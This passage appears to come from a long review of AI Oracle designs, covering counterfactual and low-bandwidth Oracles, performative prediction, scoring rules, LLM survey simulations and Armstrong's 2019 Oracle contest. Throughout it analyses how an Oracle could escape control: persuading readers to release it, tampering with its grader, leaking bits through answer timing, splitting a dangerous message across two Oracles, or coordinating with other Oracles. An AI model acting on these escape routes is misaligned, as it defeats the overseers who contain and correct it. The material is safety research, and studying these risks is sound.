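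Armstrong later simulated a harder case, in which readers' reactions created two self-confirming answers and one "cheating" answer. The cheating answer, 2.5, stood for hacking the setup or tricking a human. One predictor ignored its own influence and always gave the average of the outcomes so far. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs it settled on 4, which was self-confirming but had an average squared error of 16. In the rest it got stuck at the lowest number allowed. A second predictor, which tried 101 answers and kept the most accurate, found the cheating answer and gave it from then on. The counterfactual predictor, with one turn in ten unread, soon settled on 1, the correct average for unread turns. If people had acted on that answer, the average outcome would have been 2.

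In both simulations, Armstrong wrote the readers' reactions himself as simple formulas. The simulations show that the algebra works and how much damage ordinary training can do when forecasts influence outcomes, but they provide no evidence about what a large model would learn from the same reward.

### What the answer costs

The most obvious drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody reads it. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that someone who asks an Oracle intends to read the reply, so the question's premise is false from the start and the answer "describes the wrong world". An investor who plans around a profit of 6 will be surprised by 7.8. A government that asks whether a rumour about a bank will fade may get a yes that is correct only if the government says nothing, and then cause a bank run by publishing the forecast.

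For warnings, though, the Oracle should predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. If the Oracle says that a dam will fail on Thursday, engineers who read this can repair it on Wednesday. An Oracle scored on episodes in which people read its answer would score badly for a useful warning, so it might give a vaguer answer. Market forecasts can also defeat themselves, and Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, examines how likely this is for a recognised oracle with a large influence on prices. If it forecasts that a share will rise by a tenth next month, buyers may push the price up today, leaving no rise for next month.

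The design also needs questions whose answers a machine can score without human judgement. A program can check a predicted profit against published accounts or compare two texts, but it cannot look up whether a policy is wise. Users have to ask instead what a named person would write about the policy. A machine can score a ten-year forecast only after ten years, and the answer must stay sealed until then.

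A person must also do the work in each unread episode. If a hospital puts 10,000 cases a year to a model that imitates a doctor and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the doctor has to write up about 100 of them in full. Rubi and Johannes call the process expensive and slow, and add that it throws away useful information, because the model learns nothing from the other 9,900.

The people who asked those 100 questions get no answer from the Oracle, and some will be tempted to reword the question and try again, which can ruin the training. Suppose the Oracle's first forecast for the company above goes unread, so the investors ask again and read a forecast of 6. The company then earns 7.8, and the machine records 7.8 as the correct answer for the first episode, which was meant to be free of influence. The next forecast will be higher, and forecasts and earnings will start raising each other again.

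One reader of Armstrong's announcement, *Oracle paper*, suggested that the Oracle should assume people will ignore all its future answers too, so that users could ask as many questions as they liked. Armstrong replied that the Oracle would then be describing a world in which $n$ answers in a row had gone unread, which has probability $\varepsilon^n$, and in which the user would probably be very frustrated. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the chance of three answers in a row going unread is one in a million. He preferred a smaller $\varepsilon$, which frustrates users less often but gives the model fewer examples to learn from.

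*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* moves the erasures into the system's planning, so nobody has to lose an answer or do the work twice. The system assumes, within its model of the world, that nobody reads the answer, and computes what would follow. But the computation is not checked against real unread episodes, so the quality of the answer depends on how well the system models what people would do without it.

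### A grader nobody watches

Turner objected that the scoring program runs on a physical machine, which a capable model might tamper with. This applies to any trained predictor, but in a discussion of Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper he argued that unread episodes make the problem worse. Suppose a program scores the Oracle by comparing its forecast with a share price. The Oracle might forecast well, or it might alter the program so that the two always match. People can't check which happened, because the design depends on their not looking. Turner liked the idea of rewarding an AI only for answers nobody sees, but thought such proposals rely on out-engineering a superintelligence. He wanted an analysis of why manipulation happens and a reason to think the design removes the cause.

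Dai pointed to the sealed answer and the simple grader, which are meant to keep a manipulative answer from earning a better score. Turner thought this just moved the difficulty to building a container that a superintelligence couldn't break.

Christiano's reply to Turner, that training doesn't push a model towards tampering, applies here too, but it doesn't address the danger of a model that already plans to escape. The forum comment *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* describes the core of the design as never letting the model's output influence its training labels. A reply under it objects that a superintelligent model could work out self-fulfilling prophecies from first principles, without having seen one in training. Careful scoring can't remove that knowledge, though it does stop training from teaching manipulation.

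Michaël Trazzi, who wrote a critique of the paper, worried about the beginning of training, when a new Oracle gives more or less random answers and people read all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. One of those answers might happen to persuade its reader to release the AI. Another participant thought the chance infinitesimal, which is surely right for random text. With 27 symbols to choose from, the chance of typing one particular message of 100 characters is about one in $10^{143}$, so the chance of typing a persuasive one would be tiny even if an enormous number of them existed. The worry makes more sense for a model that already writes fluent, persuasive text when this training starts.

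Trazzi also noticed a flaw in the reward. Under squared error, zero is a perfect score, and the Oracle gets a zero in every read episode whatever it says. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1%, a learner that treats these zeros as real scores gets 99 perfect scores for every informative one. Dai proposed that the model not learn from read episodes, and Trazzi agreed that this solves the problem. Trazzi further objected that the scheme is nothing new, because it amounts to training a model in isolation and then freezing it. Dai answered that the model can start with ordinary training and then keep learning in use, as long as no human sees its answers in the episodes it learns from, and Trazzi accepted this.

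Trazzi also makes a harder point. The training data comes from a world where nobody had read the answers, but people do read the answers they use, so the predictions could be wrong by any amount. Reading the answer raises every profit by 30% in the example of the 26 companies, and it could turn a yes into a no in the example of the bank with the rumour. The hope is that side effects stay small when training has not pushed the model towards large ones, but this is a guess about how readers will react, and no property of the model guarantees it.

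All these replies assume that the Oracle cares only about the current episode. A commenter on *Oracle paper* described an Oracle that answers every question with the same manipulative message. Sooner or later someone reads the message and does what it says, and the Oracle then collects as much reward as it likes. Armstrong answered that the reward covers one episode at a time, and that if an answer is going to be read, the episode ends before anyone reads it. This describes only the reward, so Hubinger's doubt about whether training would produce a model that cares only about the current episode still applies. Rubi and Johannes think it probably would, but note that nothing in the training pushes towards this and no current test could confirm it. A counterfactual Oracle that did care about later episodes might distort its answers so that people ask it easier questions.

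### Several Oracles in one market

Sealing one Oracle's answer doesn't seal its rivals', as the commenter under Dai's post pointed out. Rubi and Johannes give the example of two companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, that each ask a counterfactual Oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each Oracle answers as if nobody will read its own forecast, but takes into account that people will read the other's.

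Suppose two Oracles forecast the profit of the company, one of the 26, that earns 6 when nobody reads a forecast, and suppose its profit depends on the average of the forecasts people read. When one Oracle's answer is sealed, investors still read the other's. If that answer is 6, the company earns 7.8, so the sealed Oracle learns to answer 7.8. The other Oracle learns in the same way, and their forecasts rise through 8.88 and 9.53 to 10.5. Both are trained only on unread episodes, as the design requires, yet they end up with the self-confirming forecast it was meant to prevent.

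Coordinated draws would keep the forecasts at 6, but every firm in the market would have to take part and go without a forecast at the same times.

Rubi and Johannes consider changing the imagined world instead. If the Oracle answers as though it did not exist, it will predict that people who want an answer this badly will build another Oracle, whose answer it must then predict too. If it answers as though nobody could build Oracles, it avoids this problem, but the world it describes may be too different from ours to be useful. Such a world could still contain good alignment research but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. A commenter proposed a milder version, in which Oracles exist but nobody can read their predictions. Nobody knows how to train an Oracle to answer for either of these worlds, because no real episode takes place in them.

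They also suggest replacing the Oracle in the imagined world with a much simpler forecaster. If the simple forecaster says 6, the Oracle answers 7.8, the profit that follows when people read a 6. The Oracle's answer therefore accounts for exactly one round of people reacting to a forecast. When people then read the 7.8, the company earns 8.88, so the answer is still too low, but by about 12% instead of 23%.

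Oracles might also help one another without any effect on prices. In another discussion of the design, a participant imagined an Oracle that is asked about tomorrow's weather and suspects that others like it exist. It could use its answer to manipulate people into rewarding all Oracles, in the hope that the others would do the same. The reply was that this works only if the message takes effect while another Oracle's answer is still unread. The Oracle must also treat its own choice as evidence about what similar systems choose. Rubi and Johannes hope that training doesn't produce this kind of reasoning, but a model could reason this way and still behave normally on every training example.

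### What scoring rules can and cannot do

Armstrong's problem is an example of what Perdomo and colleagues named performative prediction in 2020, where a prediction changes what it predicts. Economists had argued since the 1920s over whether a public forecast of social events could ever be right. Heitzig recounts that in 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, proved that a correct public forecast exists. For a single probability, suppose that announcing $p$ makes the real probability $f(p)$, and that $f$ has no jumps. Since $f(0)$ is at least 0 and $f(1)$ is at most 1, there must be some $p$ for which $f(p) = p$, and a forecast of that $p$ is correct once people have read it.

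Machine-learning researchers describe the same effect for a whole model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines a distribution map $D(\theta)$, which gives the data the world will produce once people use a model with parameters $\theta$. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers in the field look for models that work well on the data their own use produces. This is close to the opposite of Armstrong's aim. Such a model would correctly forecast 10.5 for the company in the example.

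*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that a proper scoring rule may not lead a model to make forecasts that are right after publication. For any strictly proper rule, readers can react in ways that make the best-scoring forecast false, even when exactly one forecast would come true.

Suppose an Oracle is scored by squared error, and announcing a probability $p$ that a strike will happen makes the real probability $0.2 + 0.5p$. The only forecast that matches the real probability is 40%, and its expected squared error is 0.24. A forecast of 0% makes the real probability 20%, with an expected squared error of 0.20. The false forecast scores better because it makes the strike less likely, and so less uncertain. For questions with two possible outcomes and readers whose reactions are limited, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast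 arbitrarily close to the truth, but this is impossible for three or more outcomes. In simulations, the errors were often larger than 5 to 10 percentage points.

The theorem applies to a forecaster that maximises its score, and a trained model may not do that. Rubi and Johannes give the example of an event with two self-fulfilling forecasts, 80% and 30%. A score-maximiser picks 80% because the outcome is then less uncertain. A model that has learned only to report its estimates would not systematically pick the higher-scoring one. They suspect that training favours this second kind of model because it skips the extra calculation. If so, ordinary training is safer than the theorem suggests, but the model still has to choose between the two forecasts, and nobody has specified how.

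*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) also uses multiple predictors, but has them compete to remove the reward for steering. If each predictor's reward is its own score minus its rival's, making the world more predictable helps both equally, so neither gains. The two counterfactual Oracles, by contrast, led each other to 10.5 because each learned from a world that contained the other's forecast.

Another approach changes what the forecaster reports. Scoring theory has traditionally assumed that the forecaster cannot "influence the predicted event", as McCarthy put it in 1956. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies forecasts that give a separate distribution of outcomes for each action people might take. The user scores the forecast after seeing both the action and the outcome. For the company, the forecast would list profits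 at different levels of investment. This list stays true after everyone has read it if the forecast affects profits only by changing how much people invest, but not if it also affects them by raising the staff's morale.

### Separating the prediction from the choice

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't use unread episodes. It trains a predictor on a fixed dataset and forbids any training signal that comes from the effects of the predictor's published answers. If those effects later appear in the news, they can enter the dataset for another training run, but nobody selects a model for having caused them. Users can still ask what would happen after publication by specifying the announcement in the question. For example, they ask "if we publish 7.8, what will the company earn?", and the model predicts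 8.88. Separate software then chooses what to publish, using criteria that people have written down and can audit.

They also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Among all possible predictors that fit the data equally well, some share is dangerous. Let $R$ be the largest such share at any level of fit, before training favours some predictors over others, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply this share. The chance is at most $C \times R$. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies this by at most a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million. The theorem assumes that $C$ has a limit. They expect $C$ to be small because training contains no signal about consequences, which is plausible but isn't a measurement. The bound also covers only a single predictor, and they leave the interaction of several to future work.

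When several announcements would come true, the separate software must still pick one, and Heitzig wants to remove this choice. He imagines a founder who asks an Oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer too. Announcing any of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number correct, so by picking one the Oracle would decide something about her future that she never asked it to decide. Heitzig's Oracle instead reports a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly those probabilities that can result when readers adopt some part of it and act on that part. He proves that a smallest such set always exists, so a fixed rule can select it and the Oracle has nothing to choose.

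If the answer must be an interval, and readers react smoothly and in the same direction as the forecast, the smallest interval runs from the outcome when readers get no information to the self-confirming forecast that repeated asking would reach. For the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read the forecast, it runs from 6, the counterfactual answer, to 10.5, the self-confirming one, and includes all the steps between them.

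In Heitzig's worked version of the founder's case, her chance of success is 0.4 if the Oracle says nothing. The smallest set covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out the two hopeful answers because asking repeatedly, starting from 0.4, leads to lower answers. A variant that includes every self-confirming answer gives a range of 0.10 to 0.90, which treats those answers equally but gives her very little information.

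Both versions require the Oracle to know how readers would react to announcements nobody has made, and Heitzig lists estimating these reactions as an open problem. Only the announcement the Oracle makes can be checked against a result. Armstrong's unread episodes would supply one of the missing results, the outcome when the Oracle says nothing.

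## Allowing only a short list of answers: the low-bandwidth Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a second design, the low-bandwidth Oracle. People read every answer, but the Oracle can only pick from a list they drew up beforehand.

The paper assumes the worst case, in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and has at least one possible output, $e$, that would lead people to release it. An Oracle that can write anything will write $e$, so the low-bandwidth Oracle can only choose from a list $L$ of allowed answers that does not include $e$. In the most extreme version, the list is just "yes" and "no".

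### How much a short answer can carry

An answer chosen from a list $L$ carries at most $\log_2 |L|$ bits. Two entries allow 1 bit, 32 allow 5, and 1,000 allow almost 10. Five bits is roughly one letter of the alphabet, which gives the Oracle very little room to persuade or blackmail anyone. People can build the list by judging each entry, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The second method spares them from judging every entry, but nobody knows how short a dangerous message could be.

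Suppose the list names companies and the question is which company's stock will do best over the next week. People read the answer, trade on it if they like, and compute the reward when the week is over:

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

Here $r(o)$ is the rank of the chosen stock. With 32 companies, the reward is 1 for the best stock, about 0.97 for the second-best and 0 for the worst. The episode then ends, and later events don't affect the reward.

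An Oracle limited to short answers can still be asked subtle questions. For example, people could list research projects and have the Oracle name one. They would fund that project and another picked at random, then base the Oracle's reward on how much better the named project did. Their judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective.

The list offers no protection if it contains a bad entry. *Confirmed selective oracle* describes Armstrong's earlier version of the design, in which an AI chooses one of 1,000 stocks and is scored by the stock's rank a year later. Armstrong warns that if any listed answer would let the AI take over, the AI will choose it. So one such entry among 999 harmless ones is as dangerous as free text if the AI can identify it.

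In Armstrong's simulation with a "cheating" answer at 2.5, one predictor could choose only whole numbers from −5 to 5. It never cheated, because 2.5 wasn't on its list. But the list also excluded the best honest answer, −2.5, which had an average squared error of 0.25. The predictor instead settled on −2 in about half the runs and −3 in the rest, with an error of 1 in both cases. If the cheating answer had been 3, this predictor would have found it.

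The list also has to be the only way for information to get out. If the Oracle can choose among 32 distinguishable delays before it answers, it can send 1,024 different messages with a list of only 32 answers. *Confirmed selective oracle* therefore forbids the AI from asking clarifying questions and keeps human observation of it to a minimum.

### Two safe answers that make an unsafe one

Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each Oracle picks from 32 vetted entries, but together they pick from 32 × 32 = 1,024 unvetted combinations. Similarly, bleach and ammonia might each pass a safety check, but mixing them makes a poisonous gas. Each Oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. If people read it and release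 both Oracles, each gets a much higher reward than it would have for an honest answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require people to check the first answer, reward the first Oracle and shut it down before they run the second. The first Oracle's reward then depends only on whether its own half is right.

Only some questions allow this. If one of 1,024 pipe joints is leaking, engineers can ask which of 32 sections contains the leak, test the pressure in that section, and then ask which of its 32 joints to repair. But if they need the ten-bit code to a lock, they cannot check the first half alone, because the lock responds only to the whole code.

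A single Oracle whose reward covers many questions can cause the same trouble through a series of individually harmless answers. A hundred 5-bit answers can spell out a 100-letter message. The design therefore needs an Oracle that is indifferent to later episodes, and Hubinger's doubt about whether training produces such a model applies here too.

### Questions whose best answer survives being read

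Because people always read the answer, it can change the outcome it is about. The simplest remedy is to ask about things that no reader can affect, such as which of 32 weather stations will record the most rain tomorrow. The paper also accepts questions where reading the answer changes the outcome but doesn't change which answer is best. It calls these questions "top answer preserving". The list must include a blank answer, $\emptyset$, which means that the Oracle says nothing, and the condition is

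$$\arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}\big(R(o') \mid o = \emptyset\big) = \arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}\big(R(o')\big)$$

The left side is the answer that would be best if the Oracle stayed silent, and the right side is the answer that is best when people read its answer. If the two are the same, the low-bandwidth Oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual Oracle, and nobody has to set aside unread episodes.

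The 26 companies from the previous section earn between 0 and 25 when nobody reads a forecast. Suppose we ask the Oracle which will earn the most, and that naming a company raises its profit by 3% and leaves the others unchanged. Naming the second-best company would raise its profit from 24 to 24.72, still below the leader's 25. The leader remains the only right answer, so the question passes.

Now suppose that naming a company raises its profit by 30%. If named, the second-best company would reach 31.2 and come first, as would any other company that would have earned at least 20 without being named. Six answers would each come true if given, and the Oracle would get full marks for any of them. The question fails because the Oracle would be choosing the winner. The question is worded the same way in both cases, so people have to estimate how they would react to the answer before they can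 tell whether the question is safe to ask.

People's reactions to an answer can also make it wrong. *Confirmed selective oracle* considers a market in which these reactions keep the Oracle from naming the best stock, so it can only name one in the top ten. Armstrong thinks this is fine, since a top-ten stock out of 1,000 is still very useful.

### A doctor with five options

Suppose the model imitates a hospital doctor and must say whether the doctor would choose painkillers, rest, antibiotics, a scan or a referral. This question passes the test as long as the doctor chooses without seeing the model's answer.

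The list limits the harm of the worst answer, since the patient can only get one of five ordinary treatments. But whether a treatment is safe depends on the patient. Rest is fine for a cold and can be fatal during a heart attack. If $h(l, x)$ is the harm that answer $l$ does in case $x$, the list guarantees only that the harm is at most

$$\max_{l \in L} h(l, x)$$

People who vet the list with familiar cases in mind learn little about this maximum in an unfamiliar one.

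The choice itself can also be harmful. A commenter under *Contest*, a 2019 post in which Armstrong offered a prize for good questions, imagines people asking an Oracle to choose among several courses of action, one of which would stop a hostile AI about to emerge. If the hostile AI would give the Oracle the maximum reward once in power, the Oracle does best by recommending a different course.

Nor does a short list make the choice more accurate on a strange question. A common way to enforce a list is to block every output that isn't on it. If $p(l \mid x)$ is the probability the model would give to answer $l$ when free to write anything, its probability on the list is, in the simplest case,

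$$p_L(l \mid x) = \frac{p(l \mid x)}{\sum_{l' \in L} p(l' \mid x)}$$

Suppose a whole family has headaches that disappear whenever they leave the house. A good doctor would suspect carbon monoxide and tell them to stay out until someone has checked the boiler. An imitator writing freely might give this answer a probability of 99.9%, the scan 0.06%, and each of the other four options on the list 0.01%. Restricting it to the list raises the scan to 60% and the others to 10% each. Someone who saw only the restricted probabilities would see what looks like a fairly confident preference for the scan, and no evidence that the list omits the answer the imitator would almost always give.

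### Will the model say "none of these"?

Models don't reliably choose "none of these" when the list lacks a correct answer, so adding that option is only a partial remedy. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each and deleted the correct option. They told nine models to abstain if no listed option was right. Models lost a point for a wrong choice, with no penalty for abstaining. They still chose a wrong option between 9.9% and 52.2% of the time.

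Ignorance explains only part of this. GPT-5 chose a wrong option in 10.2% of the cases where it had consistently picked the right one from the full list. Raising the penalty made little difference, but a clear instruction to abstain if no option was valid helped. On questions that Gemini 3.0 Flash had consistently solved, wrong choices fell from 31.2% when the prompt mentioned only the penalty to 9.1% with this instruction.

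These were mathematics questions, and the models were not imitating anyone. People also choose listed answers that don't quite fit, so a model that imitates them faithfully will sometimes do the same, even when its users would rather know that the list was inadequate.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) shows how much answers can depend on which options the list leaves out. The researchers had GPT-6-sol answer policy questions as 640 Korean citizens, each with a written profile. When asked to choose between two forms of housing support for families, 98% of the simulated citizens chose looser income limits for housing loans over more homes reserved for newlyweds and parents. The researchers then used the longer list from the original survey and asked for a first and second choice. Only 2.7% included either of the two policies, while 98.8% included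 dedicated housing supply, which 33.7% of real respondents had chosen.

The answers to another question, on climate technology, changed even more. With two options, 12% of the simulated citizens preferred renewable energy to recycling technology. With the full list and the survey's own scoring, the figure was 94%. Among real respondents it was 51%, so both formats were about 40 points off, in opposite directions.

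### Order and wording

Even with a good list, the order of the options affects models' answers more than it should. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a small language model answered survey questions with the answer scale in its normal order and in reverse. Its average answer shifted by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 of a step on a five-point scale. Order effects in people are generally modest. The researchers think the model's small size may partly explain the large shift, and they reduce the bias by using each order half the time.

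The order of the questions can also affect the answers. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) gave a questionnaire repeatedly to 1,144 simulated people, all played by Gemini. Up to 14% changed an answer between runs when the questions were in the same order, and up to 32% did when the order was random. With random order, however, the panel's average error against the real survey fell slightly, from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Random order may therefore be acceptable for estimating what a population thinks, but it is a problem for anyone who relies on a single simulated person's answer.

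*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier findings that models react to changes in wording that don't affect people. It also cites evidence that correcting for the order and labels of the options moves models' answers towards an even spread, which suggests that some of what looks like an opinion is a tendency to pick certain positions or letters.

### Picking an answer or writing one

If lists distort answers, it might help to let the imitator write freely and convert the text into one of the listed answers afterwards. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, tested this on 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a personal care product. Models answered as consumers with given characteristics, such as age and income. For GPT-4o, the results were:

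| How GPT-4o produced the rating | Similarity to people's spread of ratings (1 is identical) | Agreement on which products people prefer, as a share of the highest attainable |
|---|---|---|
| It picked a number | 0.26 | about 80% |
| It wrote a short answer, and a second copy picked the number | 0.72 | 85% |
| It wrote a short answer, and software compared it with a reference sentence for each number | 0.88 | 90% |

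When GPT-4o had to give a number, it usually chose 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most people chose 4 or 5. Its written answers were more varied. But a model can match the spread of people's answers without accurately predicting which products they prefer. When the researchers removed the personal characteristics, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the spread even better, at 0.91, but its agreement with people on which products they prefer fell from 92% of the attainable level to 50%. Several of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive, and all the surveys came from one corporation.

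*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) examined the conversion of text to numbers. Claude was right 87% of the time and GPT-4o 83%, both better than comparing the text with reference sentences. However, the models' errors varied only about a quarter as much as that method's and leaned in a consistent direction, so averaging many ratings would not remove them.

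A much larger experiment found less difference between picking an answer and writing one. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, produced 32 million simulated answers with ten open-weight models and compared them with four surveys from the United States and Germany. In one method, software allowed the model to output only a listed option. In another, the model wrote freely and then sorted its own text into one of the options.

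On the three surveys about voting, picking from the list predicted individual answers slightly better than writing freely, by 0.02 to 0.03 on an accuracy score from 0 to 1. On the fourth, which asked about social change on a five-point scale, writing freely was better by 0.02. This fits what Maier and colleagues found, since a five-point scale has a safe middle option, unlike a list of parties.

The two formats were about equally stable. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options and replaced their text with letters, then measured how closely each model's answers agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The largest models scored 0.74 when they picked from the list and 0.76 when they wrote first. The smallest scored 0.18 and 0.20. A popular shortcut, which uses the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer, scored 0.27 even with the largest models.

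A low-bandwidth design can use either format, because the text doesn't have to reach anyone. The imitator can write text of any length, and software can convert it into one of the listed answers. If people read only that answer and the list has 32 entries, they still receive at most 5 bits.

The study also found that the most consistent way to match the spread of opinion in a group was to have the model state a probability for every option. This is harder to combine with low bandwidth, because five whole-number percentages that add up to 100 have about 4.6 million possible combinations, or 22 bits, while a single choice among five options carries only 2.3 bits. Designers would have to round the probabilities heavily to keep the answer short.

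### What doesn't fit on the list

People who see only the chosen entry don't learn the reason for it. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that a written explanation helps researchers judge whether a simulated answer is plausible for the person it imitates. They also say that open questions bring out minority views and topics the researchers hadn't thought of. Of the 53 simulation studies they reviewed, only 11 included any free text, and only 4 relied mainly on it.

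A short list also leaves out caveats. The doctor might want to say "rest, but come back if you still have a fever on Thursday", and a list that offers only "rest" drops the part that could matter most. The patient can't ask what the doctor meant either. In *Contest*, Armstrong counts the loss of long discussions to clarify terms as a drawback of both his designs.

Free text from a model doesn't always restore what the list removed. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's clicks with those of 3,431 people who had looked at designs such as web pages and shown where they would click to complete a task. The model's clicks differed significantly from theirs in 53% of the tasks. The researchers attribute some of the mismatch to the model's reliance on associations between words, whereas people respond to what they see. If so, its explanations may sound convincing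 without matching the reasons people would give. Some of the researchers work for a company that runs studies with real participants, so they have an interest in this result.

Models may also be a poor source of unexpected suggestions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared answers by people and by language models to an open question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The typical model answer covered four themes, compared with one for the typical human answer. But the models' answers were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.535 against 0.347 for people. Almost 30% of the people wanted their data deleted, while 11% of the models' answers mentioned deletion.

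## What the 2019 Oracle contest showed could still be asked

Both of Armstrong's designs limit what users can ask, so in July 2019 he offered 1,000 dollars in prizes to find out which questions would still be useful. The announcement, *Contest*, set aside 350 dollars for the best question to a counterfactual Oracle, 350 for the best question to a low-bandwidth Oracle, and 300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entries closed at the end of August.

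After seeing some of the entries, Armstrong tightened the rules. Entrants had to state how long an episode lasts and how the Oracle gets its score by the end of it. The Oracle runs once per episode, and anyone who wanted a second Oracle on the same problem had to justify it. These rules excluded many of the questions people would most like to ask a superintelligence. One entrant wanted to ask which global risk people neglect, and another whether we can trust the Oracle. Armstrong replied that the low-bandwidth design needs a list of answers and a way to check them. A third entrant proposed asking "What is good?", and another commenter pointed out that scoring the reply requires already having a definition of "good".

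Armstrong announced the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* in June 2020. Dai won the whole counterfactual prize for any one of several entries and shared the low-bandwidth prize with William_S. Half of the remaining $300 went to cousin_it for finding a flaw in the counterfactual design. Hubinger got $50 for an entry, Christiano got $50 for criticising it, and two others got $25 each.

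### The best posts of the next three months

Dai suggested asking the counterfactual Oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in some future period. Suppose the users ask for the top ten posts of the next three months and choose a program to compare texts. In an unread episode, the machine seals the Oracle's ten posts while researchers write and vote as usual. Three months later, the program measures how closely the sealed posts resemble the ten with the most votes. In every other episode, researchers read the predicted posts on the first day instead of waiting three months for the work to be done.

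Unread episodes create unusually little extra work for forum researchers, who would have written their posts anyway, whereas the hospital's doctor had to write up extra cases for the scoring. The researchers lose only the head start they would have had from reading the model's answer.

The weak point is the program that compares the texts. Dai warned that if it is a machine-learning model with security flaws, the Oracle might write text that attacks it, and users might have to use a simpler method. A more ordinary problem is that vague text resembles many things. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) put a question similar to Dai's to several models 624 times. Each time, a model saw the papers on one machine-learning topic up to a certain date and proposed five ideas, and a second model checked these against the papers of roughly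 the next four months. When the forecasters worked from a one-paragraph summary of recent research, the small model Qwen2.5-7B had at least one match in 95% of cases, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1. A separate assessment, which ignored the outcomes, found that the Qwen2.5 models' ideas were broader. The researchers could not tell how much of the advantage came from this breadth, but a forecast as broad as "someone will make language models more reliable" is very likely to come true and too general to save researchers any work.

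Li and colleagues did not have to seal anything, because the people who wrote the later papers had never seen the forecasts. Past research is therefore a large supply of unread episodes, as long as the later papers were not in the model's training data, which is hard to rule out. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), training on such a record made models' proposals considerably more similar to later papers. By construction, the score favours mainstream or incremental directions, so a strong, original proposal that nobody pursues can score low.

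### A person who can consult the model

Hubinger wanted answers better than one person could give. His entry adapts iterated amplification, a scheme of Christiano's in which a model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help. Let $M(Q)$ be the Oracle's answer to a question $Q$, and let $H(Q \mid M)$ be the answer of a human who may consult $M$ on any question except $Q$. In an unread episode, the Oracle's loss is

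$$L_M = d\big(H(Q \mid M),\, M(Q)\big)$$

where $d$ is a program that measures how far apart two texts are.

Suppose $Q$ is whether a hospital should replace its scanner. The human might ask $M$ what repairs will cost and how many patients would have to wait, and then weigh the answers. Each of these answers is a prediction of what a human would say with $M$'s help. If training succeeds, the users get something like the conclusion of a large organisation whose members each did a small piece of the work, without paying anyone. The users fix $d$ and the random draw in advance, but they can ask any question. The human who answers $Q$ does not see $M(Q)$. In each unread episode, a person has to write an answer to $Q$, and also to one of the subquestions if the draw picks it.

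Dai asked whether the Oracle might shape its answer to a subquestion to make the main answer easier to predict. This departs from Armstrong's design because the human reads the model's answers to the subquestions before writing the answer that the model has to match. Another commenter described an extreme case in which the Oracle answers every question with an argument that convinces readers to give that same argument as their own answer. If such an argument exists, the human repeats it, and the loss is zero on every question that has subquestions.

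Hubinger considered rewarding the model only when the human reads none of its answers, including those to subquestions. With three subquestions per question and two levels of subquestions, there are 13 questions in all. If each answer goes unread 1% of the time, all 13 go unread once in $10^{26}$ attempts. Dai added that people would then have to work through the whole tree of questions by hand, and four levels already contain 121 questions. He thought it would make more sense to have the model predict what some humans would write after thinking normally for a while, which is close to his own contest entry.

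Hubinger also tried subtracting from each answer's loss the average loss of the other unread answers in the tree, so that making everyone more predictable would gain nothing. He then noticed that this has no effect on training. The subtracted amount, $c$, comes from a separate copy of the model and does not depend on the answer being trained, so for parameters $\theta$

$$\nabla_\theta\,(L_M - c) = \nabla_\theta\, L_M$$

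Training adjusts the model in exactly the same way with or without the correction, so it cannot favour a model that optimises for one answer over a model that optimises for the whole tree.

Christiano won a prize for criticizing the argument that, since manipulation does not raise the score, a model that tries to get a high score will not manipulate. He wanted people to look instead for a reason to think that training will find a model that doesn't manipulate, whatever that model is trying to do. Dai observed that this criticism also applied to the contest, whose rules invited people to reason from incentives. Hubinger had conceded from the start that his entry gave no guarantee against inner misalignment. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 paper he co-wrote, was pessimistic about most methods of this kind, partly because training on the combined answers teaches a model to expect that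 an AI wrote the text it is predicting.

### One line of criticism out of fifty

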